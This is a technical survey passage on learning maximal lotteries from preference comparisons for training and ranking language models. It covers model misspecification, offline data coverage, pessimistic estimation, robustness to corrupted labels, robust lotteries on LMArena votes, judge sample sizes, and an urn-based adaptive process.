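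### When no model in the class is right

Ye, Wu, Lee and Nan all assume that their class contains the true preferences. Nan and colleagues also assume that the class of language models contains the result of nearly every exact update. If these assumptions fail, the theorems give no guarantee.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, describe the problem as a model class too simple to represent the truth exactly. They measure it by ζ, the largest error of the best function in the class. Unlimited data cannot remove this error. In the earlier A-B-C example, even the best set of scores misses at least one of the three win rates by 14 percentage points, so ζ is 0.14.

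A model class that excludes the true preferences can still contain a close approximation to them. A rank-2 model cannot represent Liu and colleagues' example of a cycle with a Condorcet winner above it, but it can match all six win rates to within two percentage points because the majorities are narrow. A developer who finds that approximation and plays its equilibrium has an exploitability of at most 0.02. With a penalty of τ = 0.1, the regularised gap is at most 2 × 0.02²/0.1 = 0.008.

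Finding the best approximation is harder. Maximum likelihood favours functions with a small average error on the collected comparisons. As explained earlier, a small average error gives little protection once training begins. More comparisons from the new model can correct the errors that training exploits, but a misspecified function may have to become less accurate elsewhere to fit the new comparisons.

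Hong and colleagues prove regret bounds that include ζ and reduce to earlier results when ζ is zero. Their algorithm adds a bonus for uncertain responses, and the developer has to know ζ to set the bonus. The bounds apply to numerical rewards rather than comparisons between responses, so they do not cover equilibrium learning.

There is some evidence that single scores fit human preference data less well than pairwise models do. Ye and colleagues trained a pairwise model and a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the same comparisons. On the mathematics and coding questions of RewardBench, a standard test, the pairwise model chose the better answer 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. In the other three categories, the two models were within two points of each other. Cycles are unlikely when one solution is correct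 and the other is wrong, so the pairwise model's advantage probably comes from reading the two answers side by side.

That pairwise model is a neural network that learns its features. The bounds for bilinear models assume φ is known and cover only the comparisons needed to estimate Θ. A developer who has to learn the features from the same comparisons may need many more than these bounds in d and r.

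## Training from a fixed set of comparisons

Developers often train on comparisons that someone else has already collected, so they can't use adaptive sampling. Which pairs the dataset contains matters more than its size. If a pair that determines the maximal lottery is missing, no number of comparisons of other pairs can make up for it.

### A missing pair

Suppose A beats B with 60% of the vote, B beats C with 60%, and no one has compared A with C. The maximal lottery then depends on a result that is not in the data. If A beats C with 60%, A is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery is A alone. If C beats A with 60%, the three responses form a cycle with equal margins, and the lottery gives each of them a probability of one third.

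The developer can hedge against not knowing whether A beats C by choosing A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. If A beats C, the best reply to this mixture is A, which wins with probability 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − a). If C beats A, response C wins against the mixture with probability 0.5 + 0.1 × (a − b), which is at least 0.5 + 0.1 × (2a − 1) because b is at most 1 − a. The larger of 1 − a and 2a − 1 is smallest when a = 2/3, where both equal 1/3. The best hedge is therefore A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

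| Mixture | Exploitability if A beats C | Exploitability if C beats A |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0.1 |
| One third each | 0.067 | 0 |
| Two thirds A, one third B | 0.033 | 0.033 |

A developer with ten million comparisons of A with B and of B with C still cannot guarantee an exploitability below 3.3 percentage points. About 65 comparisons of A with C would resolve this uncertainty with 95% confidence.

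Bradley-Terry scores multiply the odds along the chain, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and predict that A beats C 69% of the time. This prediction relies on the model's assumption that there is no cycle, which cannot be tested with the data.

### Covering the lottery against every opponent

The dataset has to show how each response in the maximal lottery does against every other response, but it can leave out comparisons between two responses outside the lottery. For example, if B had beaten both A and C, the answer would be B whatever happened between A and C.

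Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, call this condition unilateral concentration, because only one player departs from the equilibrium at a time. They prove that it is sufficient and that no weaker condition is sufficient in general. Their counterexample is a game with two options per player and data on three of the four combinations. The missing payoff is either 0 or 1, and the equilibria for these two cases are in opposite corners of the table. In at least one case, any learner's two strategies are at least 0.25 from equilibrium, measured by the sum of what each player could gain by switching.

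That game's payoffs lack the symmetry of a preference game, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for preferences in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They construct two preference functions that a learner cannot reliably tell apart, even though the data cover a maximal lottery well under both. However many comparisons the learner has, its expected exploitability is at least 1/32, or about three percentage points, under one of the two functions.

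The loss can be much larger. Suppose a model produces only A and B, equally often, and judges are evenly split between them. A third response, C, never appears in the data. C may tie with A and always beat B, tie with B and always beat A, or always lose to both. A is a maximal lottery in the first and third cases and B is one in the second, and A and B each make up half of the responses in the dataset. The developer's best option is to give each of the three responses probability one third, but in every case some response then wins two thirds of its contests against the mixture.

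Maximising a reward is easier than learning a maximal lottery. Huang and colleagues show that, if a Bradley-Terry model is correct, a developer can train a model that earns about as much reward as any model the data cover. Let μ be the reference model that produced the responses. The coverage coefficient of a model π is the average of π(y)/μ(y) over responses y drawn from π. If π always gives the same response, and μ gives it with probability 1%, the coefficient is 100. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to this coefficient, multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. If a high-reward response is missing from the data, the trained model may fail to find it, but will still earn about as much reward as the well-covered alternatives. In a game, a missing response can also beat the trained model.

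### How poor coverage multiplies the sample size

In the bound of Cui and Du, the coverage coefficient C compares two frequencies. One is how often a pair would come up if the equilibrium mixture met some opponent, and the other is how often the pair occurs in the dataset. C is the largest ratio of the first to the second, over all pairs and opponents. For a one-round game with K options per player, the number of samples is at most of order

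C K²/ε²,

ignoring logarithms. They leave open whether the factor K² is necessary. If the dataset contains every pair, they have a better bound of order 1/(sε²), where s is the share of the rarest pair. With equal shares this is K²/ε², the familiar rate for randomly chosen pairs. With a hundred responses, 1/s is then about 5,000, but it rises to a million if one pair accounts for only a millionth of the comparisons.

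Huang and colleagues use a coefficient that suits language models, where both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ. It is the largest value, over responses y and y′ and opponents π, of

π(y) p(y′) / (μ(y) μ(y′)),

where p is the maximal lottery. Their error bound is proportional to this coefficient divided by √n, so n has to grow with the square of the coefficient. Their discussion gives a number of samples proportional to a coverage coefficient instead of its square, which doesn't follow from the theorem as stated. With a Condorcet winner among a hundred equally likely responses, the coefficient is 100 × 100 = 10,000, and the bound is of order 10⁸/ε². Measuring the whole matrix takes only about 10⁴/ε². The bound is useful mainly when there are too many responses to list, because it doesn't contain K.

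### Pessimism

A learner that treats its estimates as exact may favour a response just because the data on it are poor. Pessimism means evaluating each mixture by the worst results still consistent with the data.

For a preference matrix, the developer computes a confidence interval for each entry, P̂(i,j) ± b(i,j), and replaces the entry with the lower end. A pair that no one has compared gets 0. The developer then finds the mixture p̂ with the best guaranteed win rate in this pessimistic table. If all the intervals contain the truth, p̂ does at least as well in reality as in the table. The maximal lottery p was also available, and each of its entries is at most 2b(i,j) below the truth. So

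exploitability of p̂ ≤ 2 × max over j of Σᵢ pᵢ b(i,j).

Cui and Du's proof follows the same steps. The bound depends only on the lottery's own contests, so the other pairs can be missing. Suppose one response among a hundred is the Condorcet winner and the dataset contains only its contests with the other 99. About 660,000 comparisons then guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, although 98% of the pairs are missing. The earlier guarantee, for sampling all pairs equally, required 12 million comparisons.

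In the missing-pair example, if the developer knows nothing about how A compares with C, the pessimistic mixture is two sevenths A and five sevenths B. B gets more weight than A because judges have compared it with both of the others. This mixture wins at least 42.9% of its contests against any opponent, even if everyone prefers C to A. In that case, the hedge of two thirds A would win only 20% against C. Pessimism gives the best guarantee the data allow, but it cannot bring the exploitability to zero.

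Ye and colleagues extend pessimism to a class of N candidate preference functions. Their offline method keeps every function that agrees closely with the best-fitting one on the data, and selects the language model with the best worst case over these functions and all opponents. To bring the regularised gap down to ε, it is enough to have

n = 32 C ln(N/δ)/ε²

comparisons. With a million candidate functions, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is about 215,000 × C. Here C compares the squared errors of candidate functions on the equilibrium's contests with their squared errors on the dataset. It can be small even if the exact texts never occur in the data, provided that the preference functions generalise from similar texts. The difficulty is computational, because no one can search over all the functions that a large neural network could represent.

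### Stronger penalties as a form of pessimism

Huang and colleagues replace this search with a different penalty. Under the Kullback-Leibler penalty used in NLHF, the trained model can give a response up to about e^(1/τ) times its reference probability. Adding a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the average of π(y)/μ(y), lowers this limit to about 1 + 1/τ. For τ = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million flaw that took over at τ = 0.008, adding the chi-squared penalty would limit the flaw to roughly one response in ten thousand, up to a constant factor.

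Their reward-based method, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They illustrate the difference with a safe response of value 1/2 and two very rare responses, one of value 1 and the other of value 0. With 10,000 comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner may guess wrongly which one is good. If it does, DPO with a penalty of 0.01 will almost always give the worthless response, while χPO with the same penalty will give it less than 1% of the time.

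Another comparison of the two methods used the TL;DR summarisation data, a one-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates against a fixed baseline.

| Penalty | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

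At their best settings, the methods perform within sampling error of each other, so the benefit of χPO is that it tolerates bad settings. Part of that benefit arises because the same setting value gives a stronger penalty in χPO. The experiment also assumes a single reward. For preferences that may cycle, the paper offers a self-play method, which fits a preference model once and then trains the policy against its own earlier versions under the stronger penalty. The paper proves a theorem about this method, but the summarisation experiment doesn't test it.

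When the data cover some opponents poorly, the theorem can bound exploitability by the sum of a statistical error and the extra advantage the best opponent gains by going beyond the coverage the developer requires. The statistical error grows with the required coverage. The extra advantage is small if every strong reply to the trained model has a near equivalent in the data.

### Faster rates without pessimism

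Offline learning also benefits from the squared-error effect described in the last section. Wu and colleagues show that fitting a preference function and playing its regularised equilibrium, without any pessimism, takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons, but the constant is very large. With the same million candidate functions, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 32 million comparisons times a coverage coefficient for τ = 1, and it includes the factor e⁸⁰ for τ = 0.1.

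Their coefficient requires the data to cover the reference model, and it multiplies the separate frequencies of the first and second responses, so it can be small even when some pair is never compared. If half the comparisons are A with B and the other half B with C, in random order, and the reference model treats the three responses equally, the coefficient is only 1.8, even though A is never compared with C. The guarantee therefore depends on the two responses in each pair being drawn independently, which they are not in this dataset.

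*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves a similar rate for games with several rounds, also without pessimism. The penalty improves the dependence on ε, but the bound is proportional to the unilateral coverage coefficient, so the dataset still has to cover the equilibrium against every opponent.

### Corrupted labels

Random mistakes do little harm if they are equally common for every pair. Suppose judges pick the wrong response by accident 10% of the time. A 60% majority then appears as 58%, and every margin shrinks to 80% of its size. Because all margins shrink by the same factor, the maximal lottery is unchanged, but the developer needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

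Deliberate label changes are more dangerous because an attacker can concentrate them on a few pairs. With ten responses and equally common pairs, each pair makes up 2.2% of the data. An attacker who reverses 1% of all labels can lower one win rate by 45 percentage points, from 60% to 15%. With a hundred responses, the same attacker can reverse every label on 49 pairs. Enlarging the dataset doesn't help if the attacker still controls 1% of it.

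*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) shows how this damage depends on coverage. If an attacker alters a fraction c of the data, the paper's method keeps the distance from equilibrium at roughly order c when the data cover all directions of feature space. When the data cover only an equilibrium and departures from it by one player, the bound is of order √c. For c = 1%, the two bounds are 0.01 and 0.1, before multiplying by constants that depend on the features and the number of players. So a dataset with just enough coverage for clean labels has a much weaker guarantee when some labels are false.

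These results are for games where several agents each have their own Bradley-Terry preferences, so they apply to maximal lotteries only by analogy. Both methods are too slow to run on large problems. Nika and colleagues give a faster method for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate their choices.

### Datasets whose responses come from a few models

According to Ye and colleagues, the responses in preference datasets typically come from the starting model or from strong proprietary models, and training then moves the language model away from them. They cite measurements in which the trained model gave its responses, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times the probability they had before training. They also found an average Kullback-Leibler divergence of 456 between two models from the same family, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, which means a typical response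 from one is about 10¹⁹⁸ times less likely to come from the other. They conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic cases, and that a developer is unlikely to learn the optimal model from a fixed dataset.

These ratios exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a paraphrase counts as a new response. The preference model may predict people's choices correctly on new texts similar to the old ones, but accuracy on a test set drawn from the same dataset can't establish this. If the dataset only pairs model X with model Y and model Y with model Z, the test set has no comparisons between X and Z either.

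A dataset that compares every model only with one baseline has the same gap. It identifies the maximal lottery if the baseline beats every other model. If some model beats the baseline, the developer also needs comparisons between that model and the rest, which the dataset lacks.

A developer who can still influence data collection should therefore spread the comparisons over more sources before collecting more from the same ones. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that a sampling plan computed before training can give nearly optimal coverage for all later rounds. A developer who already has a dataset can replace every missing win rate with its worst possible value and compute the best guaranteed win rate, as in the 42.9% example. If that guarantee is too low, a few new comparisons of the pairs that keep it low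 will raise it more than many comparisons of other pairs.

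## Choosing among a few dozen models from the votes of sampled users

When the alternatives are language models instead of single texts, K is often small enough to measure every win rate directly. Thirty models form only 435 pairs, and public leaderboards already collect votes on such pairs. Khalaf and colleagues propose using these votes to compute a maximal lottery instead of a Bradley-Terry ranking. The lottery doesn't change if someone enters an inferior copy of an existing model, so a company cannot displace its rivals by submitting many variants of its own model. An evaluator can also add constraints to the linear program, such as a limit on the average price of the models in the mixture.

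### Votes from four language groups

The main data come from LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, where users submit a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Khalaf and colleagues used votes from April to July 2025 and kept 23 models that users had compared with one another often enough. They grouped the votes by the language of the prompt, the only information the dataset contains about users.

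| Language | Votes | Average votes per pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 103 |
| Polish | 4,842 | 19 |
| Russian | 3,530 | 14 |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 10 |
| All four | 37,109 | 147 |

The maximal lottery for the pooled votes puts all its probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these human votes show no cycle at the top. But 147 votes per pair is a small sample. If every pair had that many, the earlier formula would guarantee, with 95% confidence, only that the lottery's exploitability is at most 0.18.

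The language groups seem to disagree about some pairs of models. English-language voters preferred a version of Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other three groups preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the five pairs with the most disagreement, two different language groups drawn at random, in proportion to their votes, have opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time.

Much of this could be due to chance. The Opus result is based on 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. If all four groups were evenly split on a pair, samples this small would still show some disagreement between groups about seven times in eight. The five pairs are also the most extreme of 253.

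### How the mix of users changes the lottery

An invented example from Khalaf and colleagues has two groups of users and three models, with an 80% majority on every pair of models in each group. Most English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers have the same majority preferences, except that most prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle.

Among English speakers, the maximal lottery always picks model 1, while among Spanish speakers it gives each of the three models a one-third chance. If English speakers cast 51% of the pooled votes, the pooled lottery also always picks model 1. If they cast 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1 overall, and about half of the probability moves away from model 1, leaving models 1 and 3 with about 49.5% each and model 2 with 1%.

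This hardly matters for the pooled population, as in the earlier cycle of 51% majorities, but it matters more within each group. The table gives each mixture's win rate against its strongest opponent.

| Mixture of models 1, 2 and 3 | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 alone | 50% | 20% |
| One third each | 30% | 50% |
| Pooled lottery with 49% English speakers | 35% | 35% |
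| Two thirds model 1, one third model 2 | 40% | 40% |

The last row is what Khalaf and colleagues call a robust lottery. It maximises the worst win rate over all groups and all opponents:

max over p of min over g and j of Σᵢ pᵢ P_g(i,j),

where P_g is the preference matrix of group g. In this example it is the same mixture as the earlier hedge against a missing pair. The two problems are alike, since the evaluator has to allow for either result between models 1 and 3.

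A milder version assumes that moving at most a share ρ of the population between groups would turn the observed group shares into the true ones. With ρ = 0 this is the ordinary maximal lottery, and with ρ = 1 it protects every group, however small. The problem remains a linear program in both cases.

### Tests of robust lotteries

The fully robust lottery on the LMArena votes mixes four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. When Khalaf and colleagues recomputed it on 200 resamples of the votes, OpenAI's o3 also received noticeable weight, so the list of top models depends partly on the sample.

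They computed each lottery on 80% of the votes and tested it on the rest. As ρ increased, the win rates of the worst-served groups rose and those of the best-served groups fell slightly. They found the same pattern in HUMAINE, a dataset that records voters' demographics, using 15 models and four ethnic groups with 1,392 to 14,266 votes each.

Robust lotteries also appeared more stable. On LMArena, the ordinary lottery's overall win rate was about six points lower on the held-out votes than on the original ones, while the fully robust lottery's was only about two points lower. Averaging may explain part of this difference. The held-out votes provide only about 29 comparisons per pair, and a mixture of four models averages the errors in four win rates against each opponent, instead of relying on one win rate as a single model does.

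Khalaf and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from not knowing the group shares exactly. For four groups and 37,109 votes, the bound is about 0.05 in win rate with 95% confidence. It treats each group's preference matrix as known, but estimating those matrices takes most of the comparisons. With four groups and 30 models, there are 1,740 win rates to estimate, compared with 435 for a single population. The best worst-case win rate is also unknown, whereas the value of an ordinary preference game is always one half, so estimation error counts twice toward the loss. By the same reasoning as before, coming within 0.05 of the best guarantee takes about 15.5 million comparisons, 18 times as many as for a single population.

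An evaluator who knows each user's language may not need a robust lottery. Giving each group its own maximal lottery guarantees a 50% win rate in both groups of the example, compared with 40% for the robust mixture. A robust lottery is more useful when everyone must receive the same mixture or when the groups are hard to identify. It also gives small groups considerable influence. With ρ = 1, the Chinese-language votes can determine the result even though they make up 7% of the total.

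### Turning a lottery into a ranking

Leaderboards usually publish a full ranking, which a lottery doesn't provide. They could rank models by their expected margin against the lottery, but every model in the support ties with the lottery, so the order of those models would depend on sampling error. If there is a Condorcet winner, every other model's rating depends only on its contests with the winner.

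*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods for ranking AI agents from limited data. In each round, a method chose a task and two agents, observed a noisy score for each agent and updated its ranking. One set of tests used simulated scores, and another used simulated draws from published results for eight agents on 57 Atari games. The table gives the average error over 10,000 rounds of the Atari test for five of the methods.

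| Method | Error for the top three agents | Error for all eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Condorcet Optimization, refitted to all past data | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Elo ratings, refitted to all past data | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Maximal lotteries, recomputed from all past data | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| Maximal lotteries, by self-play | 0.135 | 0.057 |
| Average score | 0.242 | 0.260 |

The error for all eight agents is the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order. The error for the top three also counts agents wrongly left out. In both cases, 0 means a perfect ranking. Elo, a rating system from chess, uses the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. Soft Condorcet Optimization also gives each agent a rating, but sets the ratings to minimise disagreements with the observed results. It ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

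Recomputing the lottery from all the data gave about a third of the error of self-play, which fits the earlier point that sparring discards information. Elo did better than either version of maximal lotteries, here and on the simulated data. However, Lanctot and colleagues measured distance from a reference ranking, not exploitability. In the Atari test, the reference was the ranking that disagreed least with the 57 games, and in the simulations, every task's ranking was a random variation on one true order. Such tests favor a method that fits a single scale, such as Elo. The study also used no human votes or language models, so it gives little reason to prefer Elo when people's preferences form a cycle.

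### The number of judges and the number of comparisons

The comparison counts so far apply when a newly drawn judge answers each question. In practice, one person often answers many. Suppose 20 people each rank 30 models. Their rankings contain 8,700 pairwise results but only 20 independent opinions on each pair, so the standard error of each pair's win rate is about 11 percentage points. More answers from the same 20 people would not reduce this error. LMArena's votes are anonymous, so an evaluator cannot tell from the number of votes how many people cast them.

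If each judge ranks every model, the number of judges needed grows slowly with K. Each judge then supplies one result for every pair, so the number of judges equals the earlier number of comparisons per pair, which is of order (ln K)/ε². The earlier formula still applies because the union bound doesn't require the results for different pairs to be independent. For 30 models, an exploitability of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,950 judges.

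Each judge still has to rank the models. There are 30! possible orders of 30 models, and each comparison at best halves the number that remain. Since log₂(30!) is about 107.7, sorting takes at least 108 comparisons in the worst case. Across all judges, that is about 211,000 comparisons, a quarter of the 850,000 needed if each comparison went to a new judge. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, takes at most 119 comparisons per judge, or about 232,000 across all judges. For a hundred models, the minimum is about 1.3 million comparisons from 2,440 judges, instead of 12 million.

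The sorting method saves comparisons by inferring some preferences. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it records a preference for A over C without asking. This is valid only if each judge is consistent. Suppose every judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each pair draws attention to a different quality. If the evaluator always asks about A and B first and then about B and C, all the rankings put A above C. The estimated lottery then always picks A, although every judge prefers C to A. Its exploitability is 0.5, and hiring more judges won't reduce it.

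Asking the questions in random order preserves the cycle but reduces its majorities from 100% to 67%. Any two answers from this cycle imply a complete ranking, so two thirds of the judges compare each pair directly, and the result is inferred wrongly for the rest.

Careless answers also do more harm in sorting than in direct comparisons. One early mistake can misplace a model relative to many others. Random mistakes therefore no longer shrink all margins by the same factor, and the maximal lottery can change. An evaluator can check for both problems by asking each judge a few extra questions whose answers the ranking already implies. Ten such questions add less than 10% to the number of comparisons.

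A person may also have no single ranking of models, because they may prefer one model's answer to a coding question and another's to a medical question. The method works if each judge ranks 30 answers to one randomly drawn prompt, because those answers are fixed texts. But reading 30 answers is much more work than casting a vote on LMArena.

### An urn that approaches the maximal lottery

*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a way to get close to a maximal lottery without anyone ranking the alternatives or computing a matrix. An urn contains N balls, each labelled with one alternative. In each round, a random voter draws two balls, says which alternative is better, relabels the losing ball with the winner's name, and returns both to the urn. With a small probability r, a random ball is instead given a random label in that round.

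For example, a round might have five balls, one labelled 1, two labelled 2 and two labelled 3, with two thirds of voters preferring 1 to 2 and r equal to 0.1. If the voter returns the first ball before drawing the second, the chance of drawing a 1 and a 2 is 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. The chance that a 2 becomes a 1 through a vote is 0.9 × 0.16 × 2/3 = 0.096. Random relabelling adds 0.1 × 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.013, for a total of 0.109. The chance that a 1 becomes a 2 is half that.

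In general, if pᵢ is the share of balls with label i, the expected change in their number in one round is

2(1 − r) pᵢ Σⱼ M(i,j) pⱼ + r(1/K − pᵢ).

The first term is positive when alternative i beats the current mixture of labels and negative when it loses to it. At a maximal lottery, this term is zero for every alternative. The second term pulls the labels slightly towards equal shares. Without it, chance would eventually eliminate all but one label.

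Brandl and Brandt prove that, in the long run, the urn stays near a maximal lottery in nearly all rounds, wherever it starts, if r is small enough and N is then chosen large enough. This holds for any chosen distance above zero and any chosen share of rounds below 100%. The probability that the urn misses the chosen share decreases exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem gives no general values for r, N or the number of rounds.

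One simulation had three alternatives, 50 balls and a Condorcet winner that two thirds of voters preferred to each rival. From round 177 onwards, the winner's label was on at least 90% of the balls in all but three rounds. By round 177, only 160 of the 900 voters had been asked. Population size makes no difference, so the result could have been the same with nine million voters.

The urn takes much longer when the majorities form a cycle. For a cycle with two-thirds majorities, Brandl and Brandt used 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds. They weren't trying to minimise the number of rounds, but estimating the matrix directly gives each weight with a standard error of five percentage points after only about 700 comparisons. With the urn, however, voters can join, leave or change their minds, and the labels move towards the new maximal lottery without a restart. An evaluation site could use it to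 choose which models to show, and would need to store only the labels. Within one round, voters have no reason to misreport their preference, though someone who plans ahead might gain by influencing later rounds.

The relabelling is essential. If the urn always contained equal numbers of each label, the rounds would follow the proportional Borda rule, which selects each model with probability proportional to its average win rate. An inferior model would then keep winning some rounds indefinitely.

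### Lotteries over few alternatives

Some maximal lotteries spread over all K alternatives, as in the earlier generalisation of rock-paper-scissors. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections*, prove that a small loss in exploitability removes this dependence on K. If every voter has a consistent ranking, some lottery over about

π/(8ε²)

alternatives has an exploitability of at most ε, however many alternatives or voters there are. This is about 157 alternatives for ε = 0.05 and 3,900 for ε = 0.01.

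The proof draws a sample of that size from a maximal lottery and gives each draw equal weight. Each voter's ranking places the alternatives in order along a line, where each occupies a length equal to its probability in the lottery. The sample's error at an alternative's position is the difference between the share of draws below that point and the true share. By a standard result in statistics, the largest such difference anywhere on the line is on average at most of order 1/√(sample size), so the bound covers all K alternatives at once. Averaging over voters then shows that at least one possible sample is good enough. In zero-sum games without such rankings, the number of options must sometimes grow with ln K.

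*Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a model in which voters and candidates are points in a space and voters prefer nearer candidates. No deterministic voting rule can guarantee a total distance from voters to the winner below three times the smallest possible. Cai and colleagues show that choosing at random from a list of fixed length can guarantee an average slightly below three times the smallest possible. Such a list is easy to publish and check because every entry is equally likely to be chosen.

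A limit of 157 does not help with 30 models, because the full list is already shorter. With thousands of candidates, it limits how many models an evaluator would have to keep available. It does not limit the number of comparisons, because the proof by Charikar and colleagues starts from a known maximal lottery. A computer could search through all short lists without one, but it would need the win rates to check them.

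If the hidden winner in the earlier example beats each rival 60% of the time, testing 30 models takes about 4,000 comparisons, and testing 3,000 takes about 400,000. The final list has one entry in both cases.
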